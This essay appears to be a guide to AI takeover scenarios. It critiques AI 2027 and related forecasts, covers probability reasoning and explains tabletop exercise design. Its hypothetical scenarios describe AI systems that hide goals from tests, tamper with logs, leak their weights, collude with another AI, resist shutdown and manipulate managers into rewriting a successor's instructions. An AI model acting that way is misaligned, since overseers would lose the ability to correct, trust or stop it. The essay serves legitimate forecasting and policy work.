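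The writers produced Race first because it seemed most plausible. They then wrote Slowdown partly backward, by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same branch point. Slowdown also depends on the later safety research succeeding, so the pair does not show that one vote would decide the outcome. The AI Futures Project says that its story would be importantly different, and more optimistic, if the AIs that automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. METR's finding in early 2026 that the most advanced models needed ordinary language for hard tasks is some evidence for that more optimistic version. Alexander also concluded that a handful of company insiders would decide the outcome, because there would be no time for legislation. That conclusion depends on the one-year climb, and legislatures would have time to act if the climb took five years.

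### Backward from the outcome: RAND on extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) works backward from extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They worked out what it would take for nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet to leave no survivors.

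The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, since even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. So an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, which the team considered very hard but could not rule out. Extremely potent greenhouse gases were the clearest threat, because a few hundred million tons could make the planet uninhabitable. But the team was unsure what AI would contribute to such a plan, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The study was an analysis by three researchers, without opposing players, although The Sociable calls it a wargame.

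Working backward produced a list of four things the AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. A list like this is useful to defenders because they can watch for each item or deny it to the AI. But it contains no dates, companies or decisions, so players in an exercise have nothing to respond to.

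The list also depends on the outcome the team chose. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control could make people do the killing, and would have all the time it wanted. For anyone studying takeover, it matters more that some of RAND's conditions would no longer apply. An AI that ruled people could order them to maintain its power stations, so it would not need to be able to survive without human help.

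A writer working backward from a takeover might begin with a government that can no longer switch off the AI systems running its hospitals' supply chain. The operators may have lost access, or they may still have it but be afraid to use it because patients would die. The writer then asks who gave the systems that role and why nobody kept a manual alternative, and keeps tracing earlier decisions until reaching one that someone could make differently today.

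### Combining uncertainties: AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British policymakers five futures to plan against. The method dates from 2023, when the office consulted over 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and highly uncertain: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

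For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption and scored the resulting six factors from 1 to 5. It rewrote all the scenarios and added a more hopeful one. Progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in the last, Take-Off. Take-Off scores 5 for capability but 1 for both security and global cooperation. In it, a leading AI acquires hidden goals in training, and by 2030 it controls critical systems because governments and companies in an arms race dismissed concerns. In the most extreme outlook to 2040, the AI poses an existential threat.

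Across the scenarios, the office found that AI could cause serious harm even without dramatic improvements in capability, and that more capable systems will be harder to evaluate. It did not estimate how likely any scenario is, and it left out all UK government intervention so that departments could test their own policies against each one.

A department can adapt the set to its own needs. The Department of Health and Social Care kept only the three futures with advanced AI and revised them after interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. CFG, a European think tank, combined factors in a similar way for its AI scenarios, but cautioned that its approach may not transfer to other studies.

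*Take-Off* is less useful for studying takeover because it mostly describes a situation in which the AI already controls critical systems, with only a few sentences on how it gained that control. It also closely resembles *AI 2027*, so it would be a mistake to treat the two as having reached the same conclusion independently. Both include a leaked memo about a misaligned AI, companies that pay people to record themselves doing tasks, and a small lead that could leave an opponent "blind and defenceless".

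The three approaches work well together. A ministry could choose a world from the British set, work backward to find what an AI would need to keep control there, and then write forward to see whether anyone would let it have those things.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a way to find the weak points in a plan. The plan's supporters try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. As they write, they keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. People sometimes act against their interests, through ignorance or a failure to coordinate, but when they do in the story, the writer has to explain why.

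Writing a scenario exposes gaps in some popular proposals. Suppose a government plans to "beat China" to human-level AI and gets there a year ahead. It could spend the year sabotaging Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, license the technology to China or simply enjoy the economic growth, and a plan that doesn't choose among these is incomplete. Or suppose a law makes AI developers pay for any harm they cause. The law might prevent some risky product launches, but it would probably not persuade OpenBrain to switch off Agent-4 while a rival is two months behind.

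The project team also found a problem with its own treaty while drafting a scenario about how the US government should act. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Each country would have reasons to cheat, so a robust agreement would need a way to check what the other was doing with its computers, and much of the technology for that did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop it, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story, and also changed its current policy priorities.

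Verification is still central to the project's advice. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's July 2026 plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China and would delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo urges engineers to build the verification devices, which had been a gap in the story.

Passing this kind of scrutiny is a minimum standard. The AI Futures Project compares it to requiring a blueprint from a building firm, which a client would want to see but wouldn't consider enough to award the contract. A finished story doesn't show which details matter or how confident the writer is in each, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily picture. One reader objected that national leaders often act on ego or whim, so a televised insult could change American policy even if the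 country's interests stayed the same. That is a good reason not to assume that governments calculate well, but asking about incentives is still useful because the writer then has to include the insult in the story.

The question is also a problem for *AI 2027*. In its Slowdown ending, Agent-4 schemes to secure its future and then lets people shut it down, which Kokotajlo has since called a flaw. The story has to include an explanation for this. A writer could make Agent-4 brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or have the committee cut off its shared memory before it learns of the decision, and either might work.

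### When there are several superhuman AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* and makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists shutdown.

Competition pushes companies to release powerful models sooner. One model, while updating a hospital network's software, removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Because of these deaths, the public and the government are already alert when the memo about Agent-4 leaks. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's aligned AI, to test each other. Elara-3 reaches the right conclusion, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway.

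By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal its weights and has formed an alliance with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 later leaks its weights to the world, and over a dozen countries start using it. The two allies put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, so they bargain with Elara-3 instead. They leave Earth to Elara-3 and take three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

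When a scenario has several AIs, the writer has to work out each one's best move given the others' moves. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 stays in its data centre because someone would eventually notice an escape, and because it expects to gain more power by appearing loyal. Escaping becomes the better choice when it expects a shutdown and has a potential ally abroad.

A scenario also has to explain why the parties keep their promises. The two misaligned AIs can rely on each other as long as neither can win alone. Their bargain with Elara-3 needs much stronger safeguards. At first, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power so that nobody can secretly train a stronger model. Later the AIs jointly design a new AI to enforce the terms, and many world leaders trust it without knowing everything it will enforce.

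The aligned AI, Elara-3, helps the human side and has human support and the truth in its favour. But it has to obey the law and ask permission, while the misaligned Agent-4 can help criminal gangs and then offer governments its services against crime.

People do better here than in Race, but the additional AIs may not be the reason. The author also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, and either change could account for the difference. He followed the version in which the bargain holds, largely because it was easier to model, and was surprised that the result looked so much like Slowdown. He could not tell whether the resemblance reflected something about the world or a limit of his imagination. Kokotajlo found the story a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar upheavals happen quite often in the project's exercises. Anyone who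 commissions a scenario to learn what difference a second AI makes should ask for two versions that are otherwise identical.

### A path with no hostile act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario without a scheming AI. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can take over more of these roles, institutions will depend less on people, and people will lose much of their power to influence them. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. The effects may also reinforce one another, for example when firms that have grown rich by using AI lobby for rules that let them use more of it.

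One of the paper's co-authors personally thinks it could be more likely than not that people will lose all their power and die out, according to a survey response in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. The Government Office for Science describes people gradually losing influence in Transformation Economy, a scenario in which AI systems are generally safe and security scores 4 out of 5. People overrule the systems less and less, and tax revenue from wages falls. The office warns that people will probably become increasingly disempowered even if the systems stay secure.

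A takeover scenario could describe a benefits office where an AI drafts decisions and officials approve them. In the first year the officials change one draft in ten. By the sixth year they change one in 500, because checking takes time and their changes often make the decisions worse. The office then stops replacing the staff who know the rules when they leave. Every official makes a sensible choice, but when a new government wants to change who receives support, only the AI's supplier can tell it what is feasible.

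In a story like this, incentives drive the plot, so checking whether everyone is following theirs does more than catch mistakes. Without a villain to follow, the writer needs to track something else, such as the share of decisions that people overturn, or how many weeks the office could run without the AI. The hardest question is why nobody turns back. A slow process gives voters, unions and courts years to object, so the writer has to show what they tried and why it failed.

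### A six-step chain

A short example shows how to record what each step depends on. An AI company lets its best model run most of its research. In training, the model has acquired an unintended goal of keeping its research programme growing, and the company's tests miss it. Its research advice has been good, so executives begin to consult it on strategy. Because a rival is close behind, they let the model do more without approval. Managers who have come to agree with the model then rewrite its successor's instructions so that protecting the research programme comes before obeying an order to stop. Eventually the board tries to reverse the change and fails.

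| Step | Who acts | Ability the model needs | Permission needed | Who could notice | Relevant benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer relies on the model for research | Research managers | Completing long research projects | Access to code, computing power and training runs | Researchers who check its work | METR's time horizon, for part of the ability |
| Tests miss its unwanted goal | The safety team and the model | Recognising a test and behaving well in it | Approval for use inside the company | Outside evaluators; researchers who study its internal workings | Tests of situational awareness and sandbagging, though the model may game them too |
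| Leaders come to rely on its advice | Executives, later officials | Good advice where people can check it, and persuasion where they can't | Access to confidential plans | Board members; the advisers it displaces | Persuasion tests, in part |
| Rivalry leads them to loosen limits | Executives and their competitors | Little beyond being useful | Freedom to act without sign-off | Safety staff; regulators | None |
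| People it has influenced rewrite its successor's instructions | Managers in charge of the successor | Influencing several people for months without arousing suspicion | The managers' authority to change the instructions | Engineers who review the change; auditors | None that measures influence over months |
| Reversal fails | The board, the government and data-centre operators | Keeping the successor running, or making it too costly to lose | Control of systems that people depend on | Almost everyone, but too late | Hacking and self-copying tests, in part |

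Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before people could lose control of it. In this chain, people hand over most of the access, so the model needs less skill at gaining it than Axios suggests.

A writer who asks what happens next will find two weak points in the scenario. First, the managers need their own reason to rewrite the instructions, which they might have if the successor kept halting profitable work to wait for approval while the rival's model carried on. Second, an engineer who reviews the change might leak it, as the whistleblower does in *AI 2027*, and the writer then has to decide whether anyone in power acts on the leak.

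The failed reversal is harder to explain. A company normally keeps earlier versions of its models, so a board that discovered the new instructions within a week could restore the old model. The episode would then end as a loss of control rather than a takeover. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have kept a rogue deployment going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The chain can therefore end in takeover only if the successor is far more capable than those agents or nobody makes that effort.

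The writer could therefore let eight months pass before the board finds out. By then hospitals and government departments depend on the successor, and restoring the old model would interrupt their services for weeks. The successor also runs the monitoring that the board would use to check whether the restoration had worked. A company could investigate now how long its own board would take to find out about such a change. An exercise is better suited to exploring whether the board would accept weeks of disruption on the evidence it had, and could begin on the morning the board learns what the managers did.

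## Judging how likely a written scenario is

Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because each detail is one more thing that could go differently. For example, "a company loses control of its model after two managers rewrite its successor's instructions" covers only some of the ways a company could lose control of its model. A reader who finds each step plausible in the six-step chain, which ends with a company's board failing to take back control from an AI model, can therefore easily overestimate how likely the whole story is.

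Detail supplies motives and causes, so a longer version of a scenario is often more convincing. Readers therefore need a way to estimate its probability that doesn't depend on how well the story reads.

### Multiplying the steps

The chance that all six steps happen is

P(all six) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If every p is 0.8, the result is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If every p is 0.9, it is about 53%. Someone can think each step likely and still expect the story not to happen.

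The writer chooses the number of steps, which makes the calculation easy to abuse. Splitting a step in two doesn't make the event any less likely, so if the whole step has a chance of 0.8, its two halves need about 0.89 each. A sceptic who cuts the chain into twelve steps and gives each one 0.8 out of habit gets 7% without using any evidence about AI.

A more common mistake is to judge each step by itself and then multiply the probabilities. This is correct only if the steps are independent, and in the six-step chain they aren't. A model persuasive enough to win over the executives could probably win over the managers too. If each step has an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all six could be anywhere from 0 to 80%, depending on how the steps are related.

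Suppose the model is equally likely to be a skilled manipulator, in which case each step has a 95% chance, or a clumsy one, in which case each step has a 65% chance. Each step still averages 80%, but the whole six-step chain now has a chance of about 41%, instead of the 26% it would have if the steps were independent. Dependence can also make the chain less likely. If the model's influence over executives causes a scandal, engineers will check the successor's instructions more carefully, which lowers the chance of the later steps.

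Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, relies on this kind of dependence. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he explains that automating programming very soon would be a sign that AI progress takes less computing power and fewer new ideas than expected. Progress from there to superintelligence would then probably be fast too. Multiplying the chance of early automation by the average chance of fast progress afterward would therefore underestimate the chance of both.

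A takeover is more likely than any single scenario that describes one, because many paths can lead to it. If five independent paths each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In *AI 2027*, the AI stays in its data centre and waits, but Lifland mentions that an AI might instead escape early and release a biological weapon.

However, paths that look separate often depend on the same failure. Suppose all five work only if the company's tests miss the model's unwanted goal, which happens one time in ten, and that each path then works half the time. Each path still has a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%. So a shared cause tends to make a single chain more likely and a takeover by one of several routes less likely. Showing that one scenario is improbable is therefore weak evidence about the risk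 of takeover without also considering the other routes and their shared causes.

### Why detailed stories feel likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they described a woman named Linda as outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second option, which can't be more likely because everyone it describes is also a bank teller.

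Some of those students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. That explanation doesn't work for another experiment in the same paper, which is also closer to scenario writing. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probabilities of events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and their average was 0.47%. Nobody saw both versions, so the forecasters couldn't notice the inconsistency. Readers of a takeover scenario are in much the same position, since they rarely have a shorter version to compare it with.

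Kahneman and Tversky also proposed the simulation heuristic, the idea that people judge how likely or how close an event was by how easily they can imagine it. In their best-known test, two travellers arrive at an airport half an hour late and miss their flights. One flight left on time, and the other left only five minutes before they arrived. 96% of respondents said the traveller who missed his flight by five minutes would be more upset, since it is easier to imagine him catching it. The test measures regret rather than forecasting, so it is only indirect evidence about scenarios.

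Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, also tested scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to estimate the probability of each of several possible futures, exactly one of which had to happen. For Canada, the question was whether Quebec would secede. The specialists then worked through increasingly detailed scenarios leading to the different outcomes and estimated the probabilities again. Their estimates rose for mutually exclusive futures, so the totals climbed above 100%. The experts who drew on many ideas inflated their estimates the most, although they usually forecast better than those with one big theory.

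The people most willing to take each story seriously were also the most misled by it, which is awkward for anyone who runs scenario exercises. One easy safeguard may be for a facilitator to ask participants, before and after an exercise, to divide 100% among all the outcomes, including "something else".

### When every step is the likeliest one

A writer can also make a story unrealistic by leaving out unlikely events. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely development every month will always leave it out, although it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such events. If it had included one, readers could have correctly objected that this particular event was far-fetched.

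*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review by one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted in April 2025 that people would look back on the *AI 2027* scenario and find it too fast. Builders who plan a project by imagining each step going normally usually finish late, and the reviewer expected the scenario's timeline to slip in the same way. The reviewer argued that a war over Taiwan or a strict new law would slow AI down by more than a lucky breakthrough would speed it up.

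Even the most likely detailed story can be very unlikely. The *AI 2027* forecasters tried to get the main points right, such as the pace of progress and whether the AI would be misaligned, and then filled in details they did not expect to come true. For example, Lifland recalls giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI acquires in the story.

### The dispute over the timeline model

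The most detailed criticism concerns the model behind the story's dates. It comes from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The model extends METR's time horizons into the future, and the forecasters gave about 45% weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1, and so on. The horizon after t months is then

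H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction, here 0.1. When t reaches T₀/α, or 45 months, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon makes no difference to that date. A Reddit user who changed it in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got mid-2026 as the most likely time for a superhuman coder, although the median was 2035.

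The curve also makes the forecast date less sensitive to disagreements about how capable an AI has to be. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. In one version of the model, this eightyfold difference moves the date by only about half a year. If METR's trend instead continues at its long-run rate, AI reaches the six-week threshold in 2031 and the ten-year threshold in 2035.

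titotal then drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. There were only 11 data points, too few to choose between the curves. Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model at all.

Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and changed the model, but he rejects the conclusion that the exercise has little value. His main argument for the upward bend is that AI will eventually beat the best human at tasks of practically any length, so its horizon must at some point become infinite. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, whereas an AI that can do a 100-year task already has most of the skills a 500-year task requires. These are reasons to expect the curve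 to bend eventually, but they don't show when it will, and the date in the story depends on that. Lifland calls the shape of the curve one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with how capable an AI has to be to count as a superhuman coder.

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had added two methods that rely less on that shape. It prefers the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift today were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest possible value, full automation would take about 44 months.

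The other new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same few people guessed the inputs for each method. They concede that they may have been unconsciously drawn towards the answers they already believed.

### Research speed, missing actors and the lucky ending

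A superhuman coder matters in the story because it makes AI research five times faster. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* doubts this because researchers at AI companies already have more ideas than they have computing power to test, and faster programming does little to reduce that backlog. The reviewer puts the likely speed-up at between 1.2 and 3 times. If that is right, reaching superintelligence takes several years instead of one. The reviewer also considered the story's revenue forecasts far too high, but early evidence supports them. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

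The same review objects that countries other than the United States and China play little part in the story, and that the American leaders are reckless. These leaders are jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. Real nuclear powers have usually feared upsetting the balance between them, and would probably try to reassure each other.

MIRI's reviewer thought that giving one company a clear lead was a serious error, since competition between companies drives so much of the plot. Lifland largely agrees. When he and his colleagues started writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead. By the time they saw the race tightening, changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. In a closer race, he says, companies would trust each other less, and power would be less likely to become concentrated. The long scenario format made the forecast harder to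 correct, so readers should ask when the writer last changed the main assumptions as well as when the scenario was published.

MIRI's reviewer thinks the Slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". One, which Kokotajlo has acknowledged as a flaw, is that Agent-4 lets people shut it down, although it could have read *AI 2027* and prepared. Lifland says that he and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months. They couldn't find one with believable geopolitics, so they published a version in which people are lucky. The failed attempts show that their happy ending relies on alignment being solved within a few months. But several writers failing to imagine a safer path is weak evidence that none exists, for the same reason that imagining a disaster in detail is weak evidence that it will happen.

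### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so people can check them against events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
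|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of the year | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
| Leading company's revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached that value in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged and which graph is used. It is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. The time horizons METR measured grew at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph that the public saw, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the actual model that matched the story's dates.

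Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were on pace, such as its description of impressive but unreliable agents that few people used as personal assistants. Some of these developments were easy to predict, and the two admit that one passage was already true when they published it.

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the scenario's. That doesn't mean progress sped up, because the project had meanwhile dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects into a national effort in mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project now counts as a miss.

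Outside assessments are broadly similar. *Checking in on AI-2027* examined a prediction that agents would score 65% on a test of computer use in August 2025. The best model reached 62% in late September, and another system reached 70% a few days later, though on a revised version of the test. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by an AI consultant, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. It rated four as behind and the other 22 as just emerging or not yet testable. The tracker also states that most predictions about capabilities were running late, which is hard to reconcile with a count of four.

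The tracker also claims that the dangers are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. In the story, AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to program. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and explained the ability in much the same way. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) draws the same parallel. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped write the original timelines forecast but was the most cautious of the contributors. After a year it moved its date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

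Some of FutureSearch's other parallels are loose. One links OpenBrain's sidelining of employees who sympathise with AI safety in the story to the Pentagon declaring a whole company, Anthropic, a supply chain risk after it refused certain military terms. A judge blocked the Pentagon's decision. A reader looking for resemblances will find them in any story with enough detail. The numerical predictions are better evidence because the forecasters fixed them in advance.

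Even if all those numbers proved correct, the scenario's ending would remain largely untested. The predictions whose dates have passed mostly concern products, money, benchmarks and hacking. In the six-step chain, they support the claim that companies will rely on AI for research. They provide almost no evidence about whether managers would rewrite a successor's instructions or whether a board could reverse the change.

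### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level AI was 2028. By January 2026 he did not expect even coding, an earlier milestone, to be automated until late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. Lifland's median for a similar milestone went from 2030 to early 2032, then came forward by about a year and a half. FutureSearch attributes the move to earlier dates mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and to coding agents' performance in practice. The mid-2026 update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

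The delays and the reversal are both small compared with the uncertainty, although critics sometimes treat the delays as a refutation and supporters treat the reversal as a vindication. In the interview, before the April update, Lifland gave a 20% chance that automated coding would arrive by about the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after the late 2030s.

Since mid-2026, the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A planner who quotes one of the forecast dates as a prediction of what will happen therefore leaves out governments' decisions about whether to slow AI development, which an exercise is supposed to explore.

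### What to ask of a scenario

A reader should first ask how confident the writer is in each step. The AI Futures Project points out that "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" makes awkward prose, but the probabilities can go in a margin or an appendix. Each should be conditional on the earlier steps and come with a range. Brendan Halstead, who works on the project's forecasts, gives a good example of stating confidence. The model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, and he lowered his own estimate to 60% because the model might be missing something.

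The next thing to ask for is a list of the steps on which the outcome depends. With invented numbers, a writer's notes on the six-step chain might look like this:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Plausible range | Chance of the whole chain across that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer relies on the model for research | 90% | 80–95% | 3.1–3.6% |
| Tests miss its unwanted goal | 50% | 30–70% | 2.1–4.8% |
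| Leaders come to rely on its advice | 80% | 60–90% | 2.6–3.9% |
| Rivalry leads them to loosen limits | 80% | 60–90% | 2.6–3.9% |
| Managers rewrite its successor's instructions | 30% | 10–60% | 1.2–6.9% |
| Reversal fails | 40% | 10–70% | 0.9–6.0% |

The central estimate for the whole chain is about 3.5%. More research into whether developers will rely on AI would hardly change it. The last two steps matter much more, and both depend on how people inside a company behave under pressure, so an exercise should focus on those steps. A writer should also say which details are incidental. If the story works just as well with a different company or month, players needn't argue about either.

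Finally, a reader should ask for at least one rival scenario that starts from the same facts and ends differently, preferably written by someone who disagrees with the first writer. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternatives to *AI 2027* people produced, despite the attention it received. For the six-step chain, the rival could be the version in which the board finds out early and restores the old model. The reader can then divide 100% probability among the first scenario, the rival, and everything neither covers, and the last share should usually be the largest.

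## Designing a tabletop exercise

The six-step chain ends with a company's board trying to restore an older AI model after managers have rewritten the current one's instructions. Test scores don't show whether the board would accept weeks of disrupted hospital services to get the older model back. A designer who wants to find out should first settle the purpose of the exercise, because most other choices depend on it.

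### Purpose

Ellie Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguishes teaching games from research games in The Risk Calculus, a podcast from the University of California, Berkeley. She says a teaching game passes the designers' understanding of a problem on to the players. It can have firm rules because the designers believe they know how the problem works. A research game draws out what the players know, so they need enough freedom to contradict the designers.

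Bartels then distinguishes four purposes of research games by asking whether a game is about the problem or possible solutions, and whether its results are for the people involved or have to persuade outsiders.

| Purpose | What the designer wants to learn | Question for the board exercise | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a system | Which parties matter and how they affect each other | Who would have a say in restoring the old model? | Loose, mostly conversation |
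| Comparing conditions | Whether people decide differently when one circumstance changes | Does the board act sooner if a rival has already paused? | The same in every run, apart from that circumstance |
| Finding new options | Responses that nobody has considered | How could hospitals keep working during the restoration? | Loose, close to brainstorming |
| Evaluating actions | How a proposed plan holds up | Does the company's shutdown plan survive a day of calls from ministers? | Tighter, using technical and historical data |

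Evaluation games can expose a plan's bad side effects, but Bartels stresses that they can't prove the plan will work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead describe evaluation as judging participants' actions against a standard. Anyone who commissions an "evaluation" should therefore say whether the exercise is meant to assess the plan or the participants.

According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions in a wargame tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Sponsors are often tempted to keep adding questions until nobody can collect all the data. Bartels gives the example of a game meant to show both how government departments reach a decision and how a particular weapon performs. These questions need different levels of detail, and a technical trial would answer the second one better.

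The worst mistake is to build a game to show that a preferred plan works. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a teaching guide, recommends starting from a question and having a red-team reviewer check the design. One warning sign is that the designer can write the report's conclusion before anyone has played.

### Format

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three formats by length. A decision game lasts an hour or two. The facilitator describes a situation and asks participants what they would do and why. Their answers usually don't change what happens next, so nobody has to adjudicate, and the game works online with little loss of data.

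A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play than a decision game, but participants have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. A full wargame lasts several days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a few months to over a year to plan. It also needs facilitators, note-takers and a white cell, the people who adjudicate. Longer formats give more detailed information, but the extra detail is not always worth the experts' time. A company could run a decision game with a few directors to find the dilemma that divides them most, and then build a half-day tabletop exercise around it.

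Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, shows how hard it is to shorten an exercise. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a full game takes four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher, the game's co-creator, said the team had tried hard to shorten it further and "it just doesn't work". He also found that online players lose interest or answer email. Facilitators had more trouble following online games because private messages and video chats ran in parallel.

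A game's appearance matters less than its format. Bartels has noticed that people expect every game to resemble the first one they saw, so officers used to maps and counters may be confused by a game that consists of discussing procurement policy. The board exercise could look just like a board meeting.

### Roles

A game with few roles gives each player plenty to do, but the designer has to decide in advance whose choices matter. The early, unstructured games that led to Intelligence Rising included many kinds of actor. Those that neither did advanced AI research nor governed it directly had few moves and rarely affected the outcome, so the later game kept only governments and large technology firms. These roles suit a game about a race between great powers, but a game about gradual disempowerment would also need voters, unions and courts.

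The designer also has to find people who can play the roles. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about, but not of what the head of an AI lab cares about. Players from the United States and Europe were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw no clear link between confidence and accuracy. Even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

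The real directors are the obvious players to invite for the board exercise. Stand-ins need a briefing on what their role can and can't do, and in some of the early games the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand. If the stand-in for the chair orders a shutdown without asking about the terms of the hospital contracts, the briefing was inadequate.

Players also need guidance on how often to take unlikely actions. Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be one that the player thinks the real actor would have only a 10% chance of taking, which allows for some surprises but not too many. Intelligence Rising has no team for the AI, so a designer who wants the model to pursue its own goal has to add a player for it.

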